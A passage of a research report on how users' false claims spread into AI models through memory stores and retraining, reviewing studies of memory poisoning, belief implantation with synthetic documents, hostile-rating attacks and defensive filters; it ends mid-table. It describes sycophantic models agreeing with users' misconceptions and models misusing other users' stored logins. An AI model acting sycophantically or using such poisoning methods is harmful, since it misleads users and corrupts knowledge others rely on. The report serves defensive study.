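A user's claim usually gets recorded as fact during extraction, when the software picks out what to save from a conversation. If it saves a user's remark only as "Alice is an administrator", the model that later reads this sentence can't find out who said it or how sure they were. Someone who reads the model's answer may not even know that it came from a memory.

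As described earlier, the strongest evidence of belief drift is the same wrong answer in a fresh conversation. But if memory is on, a fresh conversation may already contain the false claim, so a tester has to switch memory off to find out whether the model's trained knowledge has changed.

### How a guess becomes a fact

Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested how memory systems store tentative remarks, such as one that Alice might be an administrator. Two products, Mem0 and LangMem, recorded this as a firm statement that she was an administrator in all five phrasings tried. A simple store that kept each message word for word never did. A third product, Zep, did not turn "probably" into a fact in any of twelve cases, but it left out the speaker's identity in all twelve claims that named a speaker and turned eleven of twelve rumours into facts.

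Kwon then had five models decide whether to grant Alice's requests for access. Alice was really a viewer, the lowest level. The table shows the percentage of requests the models wrongly granted.

| Entry in memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's clearance is admin | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| The same, with "a user states" | 81 | 47 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
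| Alice is probably an admin | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |

The figure 81 recurs because of the mix of requests in the test, so only the differences between rows are informative. Naming a user as the source made little difference except for Haiku, while using "probably" made a large difference for every model. "Reportedly" did no better than a flat statement for four of the five models.

Telling the models not to trust the memory stopped them from wrongly granting requests, but they then referred every request to a person, even when the memory was right. When the three models tested could check the memory against a staff directory, they granted no requests wrongly and referred none to a person. The directory was always correct, but a real one might contain errors.

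Kwon also told the extracting model to keep any doubt the speaker had expressed. The rate of wrong grants based on hearsay fell from 45 to 10 per cent, and the assistant still acted on firm statements. The instruction can't help when the speaker is sure but wrong, as people who think Sydney is Australia's capital often are.

A remark can also become false after the software stores it. When Alice lost her administrator role in the same session, both Mem0 and LangMem updated the entry, and the assistant did not wrongly grant any requests. When she lost it without any mention in the session, the old entry stayed, and the assistant wrongly granted 69 per cent of requests with Mem0 and 75 per cent with LangMem.

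### Whether remembered views make models more agreeable

*PersistBench* (2026) uses the term memory-induced sycophancy for cases where a user's stored beliefs influence the answer to a question that calls for a neutral, factual one. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, measured this with simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception. For questions the model could answer correctly on its own, they counted how often it switched to the answer the misconception favoured. The table gives the percentages for GPT-5.2.

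| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| The full earlier conversation | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7 | 18.1 |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6 | 34.3 |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5 | 41.2 |

The full conversation contains the misconception too, so exposure to it can't explain the difference. But the conversation also contains the assistant's replies, which extraction often discards. When the simulated assistant criticised the user's view instead of supporting it, the rate on moral questions hardly changed with Mem0 (44 to 42 per cent) but fell from 25 to 16 per cent with Zep, which seems to retain more of what the assistant said. When the user admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate fell to 7 per cent.

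Labelling the full conversation as memories, instead of presenting it as plain text, also raised the rate on moral questions from 13 to 21 per cent.

The moral results are weaker evidence about false facts than their size suggests, because the right answers rest on broad agreement among the people who wrote and checked the questions, and a model might treat a stored moral view as a guide to how the user wants questions answered. The increase on science and medicine questions was only a few points.

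Xiang and colleagues found larger effects on factual questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74 per cent correctly without memory and 56 to 63 per cent with memory, depending on which of seven memory systems it used. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 49 per cent to between 26 and 36 per cent. The researchers had planted memories that pointed to wrong answers, so these figures measure how vulnerable the models are rather than how often memory misleads them in ordinary use.

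Memory can also correct a model. When the user was right and the model had been wrong in Bensal and colleagues' conversations, memories led the model to the right answer on 38 to 43 per cent of the science questions, compared with 40 per cent for the full conversation. On these questions, the memory systems let in more falsehoods than the full conversation did without correcting noticeably more errors.

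Telling a model to be generally cautious with its memories is a poor remedy. When Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek to use memories only where appropriate, it handled conflicts between memory and evidence better in some set-ups, but its use of valid preferences got worse by 13 to 21 points. Saving a summary that includes both sides of the conversation works better. In Bensal and colleagues' tests, this cut the rate on moral questions from 41 to 13 per cent and slightly improved recall of ordinary facts. But their summaries could not incorporate later changes, so contradictions would accumulate over time.

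### Memory shared between users

When users share a memory, a claim that is true for one of them can be false for another. "My manager is Priya," for example, would be false for most of the user's colleagues. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) therefore holds that writing a claim to shared memory should never silently widen the group it applies to.

In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) pooled 763 logins from 99 simulated users, with no attacker involved. For 85 per cent of the apps that a task required, the retrieved notes included someone else's login. The models rarely used another person's login under ordinary retrieval. But when the memory lacked the user's own login and presented another person's as the user's, seven models used it in 80 to 94 per cent of runs.

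Naming the owner inside each note reduced misuse from 92 of 305 matched runs to 1, and naming the wrong owner restored much of the misuse. Adding an owner's name at the end of the line helped only some models.

Kwon, by contrast, found that naming the speaker did little. The results probably differ because an owner's name lets the model tell whether a login belongs to the current user, and so whether to use it, whereas "A user states" doesn't help it judge whether the statement is true. Names can therefore keep a model from applying a claim to the wrong person, but they give much less protection against false claims.

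### Forty colleagues and one wrong rule

Suppose a company lets staff claim travel expenses up to 90 days after a trip. An old induction slide gives the limit as 30 days, and forty employees who got that figure from the slide repeat it to the shared assistant. Another employee then asks the assistant, 45 days after a trip, whether it is too late to claim.

One kind of memory store keeps forty entries that each contain only the false sentence "The expenses deadline is 30 days." If the software retrieves the five closest entries, all five may be copies of this sentence, and then the model doesn't receive any entry with the correct rule. Many models treat matching statements as confirmation even when they are copies. Deleting one entry leaves the other thirty-nine in the store.

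A second store merges the repeated entries into one, stated as fact. This frees the other four places and removes the repetition, but it also removes the evidence. The entry would look the same whether one person had guessed or forty people had each had a claim refused on day 31.

Forty copies of one slide count as a single report, as with the reports about the restaurant in Canberra, while forty separate refusals would be very strong evidence. The model should respond very differently to these cases, but it can't tell them apart once the reports are merged into a single fact.

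A third store keeps one entry with the speakers, dates and sources: "Forty employees said between March and June that the expenses deadline is 30 days. Six cited the 2023 induction slides and the rest gave no source. Nobody has checked this against the finance policy." The entry shows that the claim may come from a single source and that there is a policy to check. When someone in finance says the limit is 90 days and links to the policy, the assistant can compare it with the sources in the entry. It can't be sure that the other 34 employees relied on the slides, but it can ask them whether they did.

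The wording of a memory entry still matters. Given Kwon's results, a model might well act on "Forty employees state that the deadline is 30 days", so the same sentence has to mark the claim as unchecked.

### ConsistencyGate

Software can also test a claim before storing it. In Zhang and Li's *ConsistencyGate* (2026), a model rates how well a text *c* supports a proposed memory *m*, on a scale from 0 (contradicted) to 1 (fully supported). It does this *K* times, and the software stores the memory only if the average reaches a threshold τ:

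$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_k(m,c)\ \ge\ \tau$$

Zhang and Li recommend five ratings and a threshold of 0.7.

The errors this gate catches depend on the text it compares each memory with. The basic version uses the passage from which the software extracted the memory, so it catches copying errors, such as a graduation date of 2015 when the user said 2012. It would let the 30-day rule through, because the employees did say it. In the tests on real conversations, the software instead checked whether the existing memory supported each claim.

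The researchers paired each true claim with a false version, so 50 per cent of the claims in a store that accepted everything would be false. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-32B as percentages, and the last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Test | False share of admitted claims | True claims admitted | False claims admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short artificial texts | 1.2 | 100 | 1 |
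| Long conversations (LoCoMo) | 34.1 | 58 | 30 |
| Conversations about personal details (MSC) | 36.7 | 93 | 54 |

The near-perfect results in the first row come from short, unambiguous texts, and Zhang and Li treat them as an upper bound. In the long conversations, the gate blocked 70 per cent of the false claims but also 42 per cent of the true ones, even though the researchers had already put every true fact into the memory. In the MSC conversations, it admitted more than half of the false claims. A stronger model, Llama-3.3-70B, did better on the long conversations, admitting 68 per cent of the true claims with a false share of 19 per cent.

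Such a gate might also keep out true changes and protect any falsehood that arrived first. These tests don't show whether it would, because the true version was always in memory before the false one appeared. A rule that favoured whatever came first would have scored well. The false versions also changed just one plausible detail, such as naming Germany instead of Sweden, so nothing in the claims shows which is true.

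If the falsehood were stored first, the gate would presumably behave the same way. At the rates from the long conversations, it would reject about 70 per cent of corrections and admit 58 per cent of repetitions of the falsehood. Finance's message about the 90-day limit would probably be rejected because the assistant's memory already listed the limit as 30 days. The objection therefore seems sound for any gate that compares a claim only with existing memory.

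*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the extreme case, a memory store that rejects every update. The store kept out every corrupted memory, but the models correctly answered only 2.2 per cent of questions that depended on a legitimate update. A simple consistency check seemed to work much better, cutting the share of answers that followed corrupted memories from 63 to 20 per cent while lowering accuracy on ordinary tasks by less than a point. But those tasks did not depend on updates, so they couldn't show whether the check accepted true changes. The check also treated language about replacing something as a warning sign, even though honest announcements of new rules use the same language.

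The alternative is to store the new claim beside the old one, with dates and sources, and let the model choose between them, which requires a capable model. In Xiang and colleagues' tests of changed preferences, the memory system A-Mem gave Qwen3-8B both the old and new versions 99 per cent of the time, but Qwen answered correctly in only 24 per cent of those cases. With the same system, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 73 per cent of the questions correctly.

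### Corrupted memories in larger stores

Gao and colleagues tested whether false entries matter less as a store fills up with good ones, using deliberately corrupted memories in Mem0 and MemGPT with Qwen3-32B and GPT-5. As the history grew from 50 records to 500, the share of answers that followed the corrupted memories fell by 11 to 25 percentage points, but it was still 39 to 44 per cent at 500 records.

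A larger memory gives little protection because the software picks entries that resemble the question. A false entry about expenses therefore competes mainly with other entries about expenses, and only about a tenth of the added records shared the corrupted entry's subject area. The retrieval method mattered a great deal. When Mem0 matched entries by meaning alone, rather than by both meaning and keywords, the share at 500 records fell to about 21 per cent and accuracy on ordinary tasks rose.

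These percentages apply only to questions chosen to bring up the corrupted memory. The entries were written to mislead, and honest mistakes may be more or less persuasive.

Deleting the corrupted entries works well if someone can identify them. When Gao and colleagues deleted them and ran retrieval again, 90 to 96 per cent of the affected answers became correct. Deletion is harder once the software has built new entries from the old ones. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of agents that wrote reusable procedures based on earlier ones. Removing the harmful originals recovered little of the lost performance, while removing everything derived from them recovered more, but not all of it. In the expenses example, a reminder to "file all claims within 30 days" could remain after the entry it came from is deleted, unless the store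 records which entries each new one was based on.

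## False claims that enter the weights through retraining

A falsehood in a model's weights has no single entry to delete, unlike one in a memory store, because training spreads it across numbers that also encode other things. It can also reach everyone who uses the model. Whether a false claim enters the weights depends on how often the training text repeats it, how the text presents it and what the developer decides to train on.

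### Why training on a sentence makes it more probable

During training, software compares the model's predictions with a real text and adjusts the weights to make that text more probable. For a text *y* that follows a prompt *x*, it reduces the loss

$$L=-\sum_{t}\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where *y<sub>t</sub>* is the token at position *t*. Nothing in this formula measures truth. If the text says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, training reduces the loss on the last word by making "Sydney" more probable after the others.

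As a simplified example of repetition, suppose that a model has only two possible answers, Sydney and Canberra, that it gives Sydney a probability of *p*, and that training adjusts the log odds directly. A sentence that names Sydney raises the log odds of Sydney by κ(1 − *p*), and one that names Canberra lowers them by κ*p*, where κ is the step size. If *p* starts at 0.1 and κ is 1, one sentence naming Sydney raises *p* to 0.21, a second copy raises it to 0.37 and a third to 0.53. Each copy moves the log odds slightly less than the last, but only because *p* has risen, whereas a Bayesian who knew that the sentences were copies would update only on the first.

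Sentences that name Canberra push the other way. If a share ρ of the sentences name Sydney, the two pushes cancel on average when

$$\rho(1-p)=(1-\rho)p,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\rho$$

If a model trains long enough on text that sometimes gives Australia's capital as Sydney and sometimes as Canberra, the probability it assigns to Sydney settles near the share of sentences that name Sydney. A thousand pages copied from one quiz card raise that share as much as a thousand pages whose writers each checked the claim. Real models are more complicated, because each weight affects many facts and the surrounding words also affect the prediction. A model could learn, for example, to predict Sydney on a quiz card and Canberra in an encyclopaedia.

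When a claim is repeated in context, the model can access all the copies at once, so it could compare them and discount the repeats, though many models don't. In training, the copies usually arrive in separate documents, and each is processed without access to the others. A note that identifies one page as a reprint does not identify the others. However, training also includes many correct sentences about Canberra, which a single conversation usually lacks.

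### Continued training on true and false statements

Developers can update a model by continual pre-training, which continues its original training on newer text. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tested how false statements affect a model during such an update. They trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, on statements about 52 facts. Each fact had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one, such as "cheetah" and "tiger" for the fastest animal. The statements imitated several kinds of writing, including news reports and forum posts, and 10, 50, 90 or 100 per cent of them gave the wrong answer.

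Typically, 25 to 35 per cent of the models' replies gave neither the true nor the false answer, and that share changed little as the falsehoods increased. The last column of the table shows the estimated share of false answers among clear replies, assuming that 30 per cent of replies were unclear throughout.

| False statements in the training text (%) | False answers (%) | False answers among clear ones (%) |
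|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5–9 | 7–13 |
| 50 | 27–33 | 39–47 |
| 90 or 100 | 55–64 | 79–91 |

These estimates are rough, but they stay fairly close to the share of false statements in the text, as the simplified model predicts. (The paper's abstract gives a figure of over 55 per cent for the whole range from half false to all false, but the detailed results reach it only at 90 per cent.)

The models mostly moved from the right answer to the wrong one without becoming noticeably less decided. Their preferences stayed stable over long stretches of training and then changed quickly. When every statement was false, the shift became visible after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps. The change looks abrupt partly because the measure records only which of two answers a model prefers. In the simplified model, the probability of Sydney rises steadily with each copy, but the preferred answer changes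 only at the third. A developer who tracked only the preferred answer would therefore get little warning.

Ordinary tests could also miss the change. Scores on TruthfulQA, a standard test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods, stayed largely stable, while scores on a test of common sense fell sharply. The models also gave fewer correct answers to questions in Russian, but there they tended to give unclear answers rather than the false one.

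The training text contained only statements about the chosen facts. The experiment therefore shows what can happen to a model's belief about a fact when false statements about it rival or outnumber true ones in an update. It doesn't show how many users would have to repeat a falsehood to produce such an update, which would normally contain a lot of other text.

### How deep an implanted claim goes

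A model may state a false claim when asked directly but never use it in other tasks. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, use the term "belief depth" for how far an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in its original training. They test whether the model applies the claim to related problems, whether it maintains the claim under scrutiny, and whether its internal activity for the claim resembles its activity for true statements.

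To implant a claim, the researchers had another model write 40,000 documents set in a world where the claim was true, such as textbooks, research papers and news articles. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on a mix of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. They did this separately for 24 false claims. The most plausible concerned recent events, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. Others were technical, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air. The most absurd contradicted basic knowledge, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of its square.

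One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. To test whether the model would apply it, the researchers asked it to write software for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. For most of the claims, the trained models relied on the falsehood in tasks like these. They usually kept to it even when told they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, or when another model argued against it for four turns. Extra reasoning made little difference. Qwen3-32B, trained on the cake claim, noted in one transcript that 350°F was common advice and still chose 450°F.

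The researchers also put the false claims in a system prompt without retraining the model. The model again applied them to related tasks, but it often abandoned them under pressure. A falsehood in the context competes with intact trained knowledge, whereas retraining changes that knowledge.

Claims that contradicted basic world knowledge stayed fragile even after training. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This is probably because the law conflicts with much else the model has learned, such as how planets orbit. Training on documents about the new law changes the answer to a direct question but leaves much of the conflicting knowledge in place, and the model can still use that knowledge when it has to check the claim.

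The internal measurements support the same conclusion. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained a classifier to recognise false claims from the model's activity. It detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events shortly before it. This doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the claims, since the classifier may have detected something odd about the generated documents.

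Slocum and colleagues found that the higher the probability a model assigned to a false answer before training, the more deeply the claim tended to take hold (*r*<sup>2</sup> near 0.6 on most tests). Churina and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, because their models shifted further on common facts than on specialised ones. But they measured the preference between two answers, which is a less demanding test than most of those Slocum and colleagues used. A model might recite a falsehood about a familiar subject and still drop it after reasoning about it.

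The variety of the documents mattered more than their apparent authority. With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as varied documents on direct questions, but much worse when the model had to apply the claim. If thousands of users only write "The capital is Sydney", a model trained on their messages may learn to repeat the claim but not to use it when planning a trip. Users who mention it in itineraries, homework and letters to politicians would supply the variety that helps the model learn to apply it.

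It made no clear difference whether the training documents were attributed to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones or to nobody. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will discount a claim in its training text because the source looks unreliable. When claims appear in a prompt, though, models follow a textbook far more often than they follow an ordinary user.

The false beliefs typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, and the absurd claims took more. A popular chatbot could easily receive that many messages with the same mistake. In this experiment, however, the false documents made up half of the training text, and the other half included nothing meant to correct them.

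### Falsehoods labelled as false

Newspapers and fact-checkers often repeat a falsehood to deny it. Adding a warning such as "The document below is false" may not make such text safe to train on, because the training loss still rewards the model for predicting every sentence after the warning. To avoid learning the claim as true, the model would have to make it more probable only after the warning, but changes to shared weights seldom stay confined to one context. Slocum and colleagues began each of their documents with the same neutral tag, partly to stop the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations. The tag helped, but the model still believed the claim when a question called for it.

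The LessWrong user gabeorosan tried several ways of labelling a document as false after reading a paper on "negation neglect". An outright denial at the start of the document mostly failed to stop models from believing its claims. Belief fell significantly when the label attributed the document to a known fiction author or had a credible expert call the claim false. gabeorosan suggests that these labels worked better because they resemble text from the models' earlier training, while a bare logical denial does not.

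This result comes from a short forum post about ongoing experiments, so it is weak evidence. It doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that the authority of a document's sources hardly matters, because everyone in those documents supported the claim, while here the expert contradicted it.

The wording of a correction may affect what a model learns from it. "It is false that Sydney is Australia's capital" links Sydney with "Australia's capital" without naming the real capital. "Australia's capital is Canberra, not Sydney" also trains the model to produce the right answer.

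### Training on users' ratings

After it withdrew a version of GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI described in unusual detail how it updates ChatGPT, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company first trains a model on examples of ideal answers and then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct and whether users like it, and the balance between them shapes how the model behaves.

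The withdrawn update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The results of its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight.

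The episode made GPT-4o more agreeable in general, but it is not known to have taught the model any particular falsehood. The general change can matter more for belief drift, because a more agreeable model goes along with whatever each user already believes. The ratings could cause this without containing any false claims, since people tend to rate agreement highly.

Ratings can also implant a specific claim. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a hostile user who could only chat with a model and rate its answers. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on those ratings and ordinary feedback. In one test, the user promoted the claim that an invented animal exists. The trained model chose the false statement over the true one up to 65 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent before training. Its general abilities hardly changed, so a routine check would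 not have revealed the problem.

The number of hostile ratings mattered more than their share of the total. In a test with false financial news, the model picked the false headline 34 per cent of the time without hostile ratings and 73 per cent of the time with them, even when ordinary ratings outnumbered them a hundred to one. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the hostile ratings all push in one direction, while ordinary ratings concern other subjects and do little to cancel them. A company therefore can't rely on the volume of its feedback to outweigh one persistent person's ratings.

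Most of these figures come from two-option questions, which overstate the danger. When the model answered in its own words, it usually went back to what it had said before training. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were hostile, the false claim appeared in only 16 per cent of these answers. A different training method, direct preference optimisation, produced rates of 11 per cent on two-option questions and 5 per cent in free answers, although the researchers describe the effect as comparable. The researchers had no access to the safeguards that commercial systems may use.

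Users who are honestly mistaken have less influence, because they can only rate answers the model has given. If a chatbot always says Australia's capital is Canberra, a user who thinks it is Sydney can rate that answer down but has no Sydney answer to rate up. Once sycophancy leads the model to say "Sydney" now and then, such users can start to reward that answer.

### What companies disclose about training on users

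Most public information is about which conversations a company may use for training. OpenAI also lets API customers opt in to having their data used, for example by giving feedback in its testing tool. It says it takes steps to reduce personal information in its training data.

When a user rates an answer, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train its models on the feedback. It removes the link to the user's identity first. This protects privacy but could make it harder to detect that one person submitted several hundred ratings, unless the company counts each person's ratings before removing the link.

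OpenAI's help page doesn't explain how the company selects conversations, whether anyone checks the claims in them, or how much one person's feedback can count. The company's account of the withdrawn update names the kinds of reward signal but not how much each counted. Outsiders therefore can't work out how likely a popular falsehood is to pass from users' chats into the next model.

How readily a model absorbs users' false claims when it is trained on conversations would depend heavily on whether it learns to predict both sides or only the assistant's replies. Slocum and colleagues compared the two methods using invented chats that taught a false claim. Training on both sides implanted the claim about as well as training on documents, while training on the replies alone, which is standard practice, worked less well. Training only on replies therefore gives some protection against users'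 false claims, but not when the assistant has agreed with them, because the falsehood is then in its reply.

### A model that learned from its users every night

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied continual learning in a small model, Qwen3 with 0.6 or 1.7 billion weights. The model worked on 30 tasks a day for simulated users, and each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Kongsilp ran this experiment 127 times with different judges, for between two weeks and a year each time. The model was learning how to complete tasks rather than learning facts, but the experiments are good evidence about how far a user's approval can guide learning.

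In an online shop, a judge that always had access to the true outcome raised the model's score from about 13 out of 100 to 62 within a week, and the score stayed near that level. When the model judged its own work, its score improved at first and then lost most of the gain. In year-long runs where it also received the user's comments, it ended with an average score of 5.

Kongsilp then built a separate judge that read only the user's request and reaction. It scored polite thanks as success. In one case, the model bought nothing for a simulated shopper, who thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the judge gave that reaction the top score. Three of five runs collapsed after the first night because they had trained on one to three such failures.

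A revised judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. It misread 1 per cent of polite complaints and farewells as success, compared with 15.8 per cent for its predecessor. Four of five runs then stayed near the best possible score for two weeks, but all four had fallen to between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though few of their lessons were wrong. The runs were learning from only about two attempts a day, and Kongsilp doesn't know whether this caused the decline.

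Reading users' reactions more accurately could not help when the users did not know the outcome. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers couldn't see the database that recorded whether the agent had changed a booking. They sincerely thanked the agent after failures as well as successes, and 80 per cent of the attempts that the judge accepted had failed. For the larger model, the share of tasks completed fell from 23 to 4 per cent in a month. It still fell to 13 per cent when the judge was given the true outcome, so false approval was not the only cause.

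Users who ask factual questions often can't tell whether the answer is correct. Someone who thinks that Sydney is Australia's capital will sincerely thank a chatbot for saying so. Approval from users who asked because they didn't know the answer is therefore much weaker evidence that it is correct than approval from users who can check the result, for example by running a program.

### Choosing what to learn

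A developer can also filter claims before training on them. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (Metales and Grabenheinrich, 2026) compared several filters on a stream of short claims, using three small models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights. The stream contained true facts about invented people, which the models could not have known, lies about those people, and lies about real facts the models knew. In the main tests, lies made up 30 per cent of the new facts and lies combined. Later tests added 100 true updates to facts the models knew.

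**Surprise.** Some methods for continual learning save effort by training only on what the model doesn't expect. For a claim *c* with a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, surprise is

$$s_\theta(c)=\frac{-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)}{|y|}$$

where θ stands for the current weights and |*y*| for the number of tokens in the answer. This is the training loss from the start of the section, averaged over the answer's tokens. The filter accepted claims with a surprise above 1. In the opening example of this report, the model gave Canberra a probability of 0.90 and Sydney 0.09. If each name is one token, their surprise is about 0.1 and 2.4, so the filter would skip the true claim and train on the false one.

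With surprise as the only check on which claims they trained on, the models absorbed 99 to 100 per cent of the lies about known facts and 68 to 86 per cent of those about invented people. This was partly a result of training on unchecked claims at all, since a model trained on the same number of randomly chosen claims still absorbed 89 per cent of the lies about known facts. Selecting claims by surprise raised that figure, but it didn't raise the overall share of lies in the training data.

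The lies often failed to carry over to reworded questions. When a question used the same wording as the training claim, the model trained by surprise stated 98 per cent of the lies about known facts in its own free answers. For reworded questions, the rate was at most 37 per cent in every system tested. This fits the finding that varied documents make a belief spread to other tasks.

**Conflict with the original model.** A second filter compares the claim with the answer *ŷ* that the original model, with weights θ<sub>0</sub>, would have given to the same prompt:

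$$g(c)=s_{\theta_0}(c)-s_{\theta_0}(\hat y)$$

The filter holds a claim back if this gap is 6 or more, which means that the original model gives the claim's tokens a geometric mean probability about 400 times lower than that of the tokens in its own answer. The filter uses the original model because the current one may already have learned some false claims.

Metales and Grabenheinrich measured how well the gap separates lies from true claims using the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen lie has a larger gap than a randomly chosen true claim. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. The AUC was 0.78 to 0.83 for lies about known facts against true facts about invented people, but 0.53 for lies against legitimate updates. The filter held back 77 per cent of those lies and 75 per cent of the updates.

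The gap therefore shows whether a claim contradicts what the model already believes, not whether the claim is false. The filter could hold back the news that Kazakhstan's capital is Astana if the model had learned that it is Nur-Sultan, and it would reject corrections to anything false the model learned in its original training. It also can't recognise lies about invented people (AUC 0.49), because the model has no earlier beliefs about them.

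It would also let some popular misconceptions through. In the Canberra example, the gap for Sydney is only 2.3, well below 6, because the model already rates Sydney as fairly plausible. Anyone with access to the original model could choose lies with a small gap.

Another language model can act as a judge of whether a claim is true. When the researchers simulated judges of different accuracy, the learner absorbed nearly every lie that the judge approved and very few that it rejected. Real judges made different mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash approved only about 2 of roughly 170 lies, but it also rejected almost every true claim that came without a source. In the experiments described earlier, the same model accepted most false claims after a single news report, but here the researchers gave it a bare claim and told it to be a strict fact-checker.

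Two smaller judges, phi4 and Llama 3.2, accepted only 30 and 40 per cent of legitimate updates, even when given a trusted source and told it was correct. Their outdated knowledge seems to have outweighed the source. A strict judge therefore has the same weakness as the conflict filter, and each may miss the other's mistakes.

Software developers use regression tests to check that a change hasn't broken anything that used to work. Here, the test measured whether training on a batch of claims had damaged the model's knowledge of other facts, and cancelled the training if it had. This did little to filter out lies. With a judge that was right 60 per cent of the time, lies made up 22.0 per cent of the learned claims with the test and 22.2 per cent without it. Learning that Sydney is Australia's capital hardly affects what a model knows about chemistry, so a test on unrelated facts can't detect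 the error. The test also reduced the share of true new facts the model learned from 60 to 46 per cent, because cancelling a batch discarded its true claims along with the false ones.

The last filter takes the claims that the conflict filter held back and checks them against a trusted source. If the source gives the same answer, the model learns the claim without asking the judge. The table shows results for the smallest model, with a simulated judge that was right 90 per cent of the time and sources available for half of the claims.

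| Filters | Updates learned (%) | New facts learned (%) | Lies about known facts believed (%) | Lies per 1,000 learned claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise only | 99 | 77 | 100 | 257 |
| Surprise and judge | 90 | 81 | 18 | 44 |
| Surprise, judge and conflict | 24 | 60 | 7 | 32 |
| The same, with trusted sources | 62 | 72 | 9 | 24 |

Adding the conflict filter to the judge blocked most of the remaining lies about known facts, but also most of the legitimate updates. Using trusted sources recovered many of those updates. It let in no lies directly, but only because the researchers had assumed that no source would ever support a lie. When all the legitimate updates had sources, the model learned 98 per cent of them.

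They then dropped that assumption. When an attacker could plant matching sources for 30 per cent of the lies about known facts, the model believed 29 per cent of those lies instead of 8 per cent, and it learned 65 lies per 1,000 claims, compared with 41 for the judge alone. When 30 per cent of the sourced updates came with a source that still gave the old answer, the model learned no extra lies, but the share of updates it learned fell from 63 to 48 per cent.

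Planting does so much damage because it lowers the likelihood ratio of a match, which is how many times more often true updates have a matching source than lies do. If half of the true updates have a matching source and no lies do, a match is conclusive. If 10 per cent of the lies also have one, a match multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.5/0.1, or 5, and at 30 per cent by only about 1.7. The filter still treats every match as proof. A better filter would give a match less weight as planted sources became more common, but this would require an estimate of how common they were.

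None of these filters can deal with a claim that is new, has no source and contradicts nothing the model knows. Metales and Grabenheinrich propose keeping such a claim in an erasable memory, with a record of its provenance, until enough independent reports arrive to justify training on it. They take the principle from the study of hadith, the reported sayings of Muhammad, where scholars accept a report as *mutawatir* if so many separate chains of narrators carry it that they could hardly have agreed on a falsehood. Nobody has yet tested the proposal on a model. It would depend on telling independent reports from copies, which isn't always possible from the text alone. But a claim that turned out to be false before training could still be erased.

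## How to measure calibrated resistance

A test of calibrated resistance has to measure how a model responds to good evidence as well as to unsupported claims. Many sycophancy tests measure only the response to unsupported claims. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), for example, focuses on how often models abandon a correct answer when a user disagrees. A model that never changed its answers would score perfectly, even if it kept calling Kazakhstan's capital Nur-Sultan after users showed it evidence that the city was renamed Astana in 2022.

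According to *FIGS* (2026), SycEval, a 2025 test by Fanous and colleagues, disputes a model's answer and counts any change between right and wrong as sycophancy, even if the model has corrected its own mistake. *PARROT* (2025) gives SycEval's overall rate as about 58 per cent and says that most of these changes were from wrong to right. SycEval also reports each direction separately, and those figures are much more useful than the total.

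### Sensitivity and willingness to change

Signal detection theory separates how well a model tells true claims from false ones and how willing it is to accept claims at all. It treats the model as an observer that accepts a claim when the evidence for it passes some threshold. Let *H* be the share of true corrections the model accepts and *F* the share of false claims. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives the standard formulas for the sensitivity *d′* and the criterion *c*:

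$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 20 per cent becomes −0.84 and 80 per cent becomes 0.84. A higher sensitivity means the model separates true claims from false ones better, and a higher criterion means it changes its answer less readily. The formulas assume that the evidence for true and false claims follows two bell curves of equal width.

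The table applies them to three invented models.

| Model | False claims accepted (%) | True corrections accepted (%) | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
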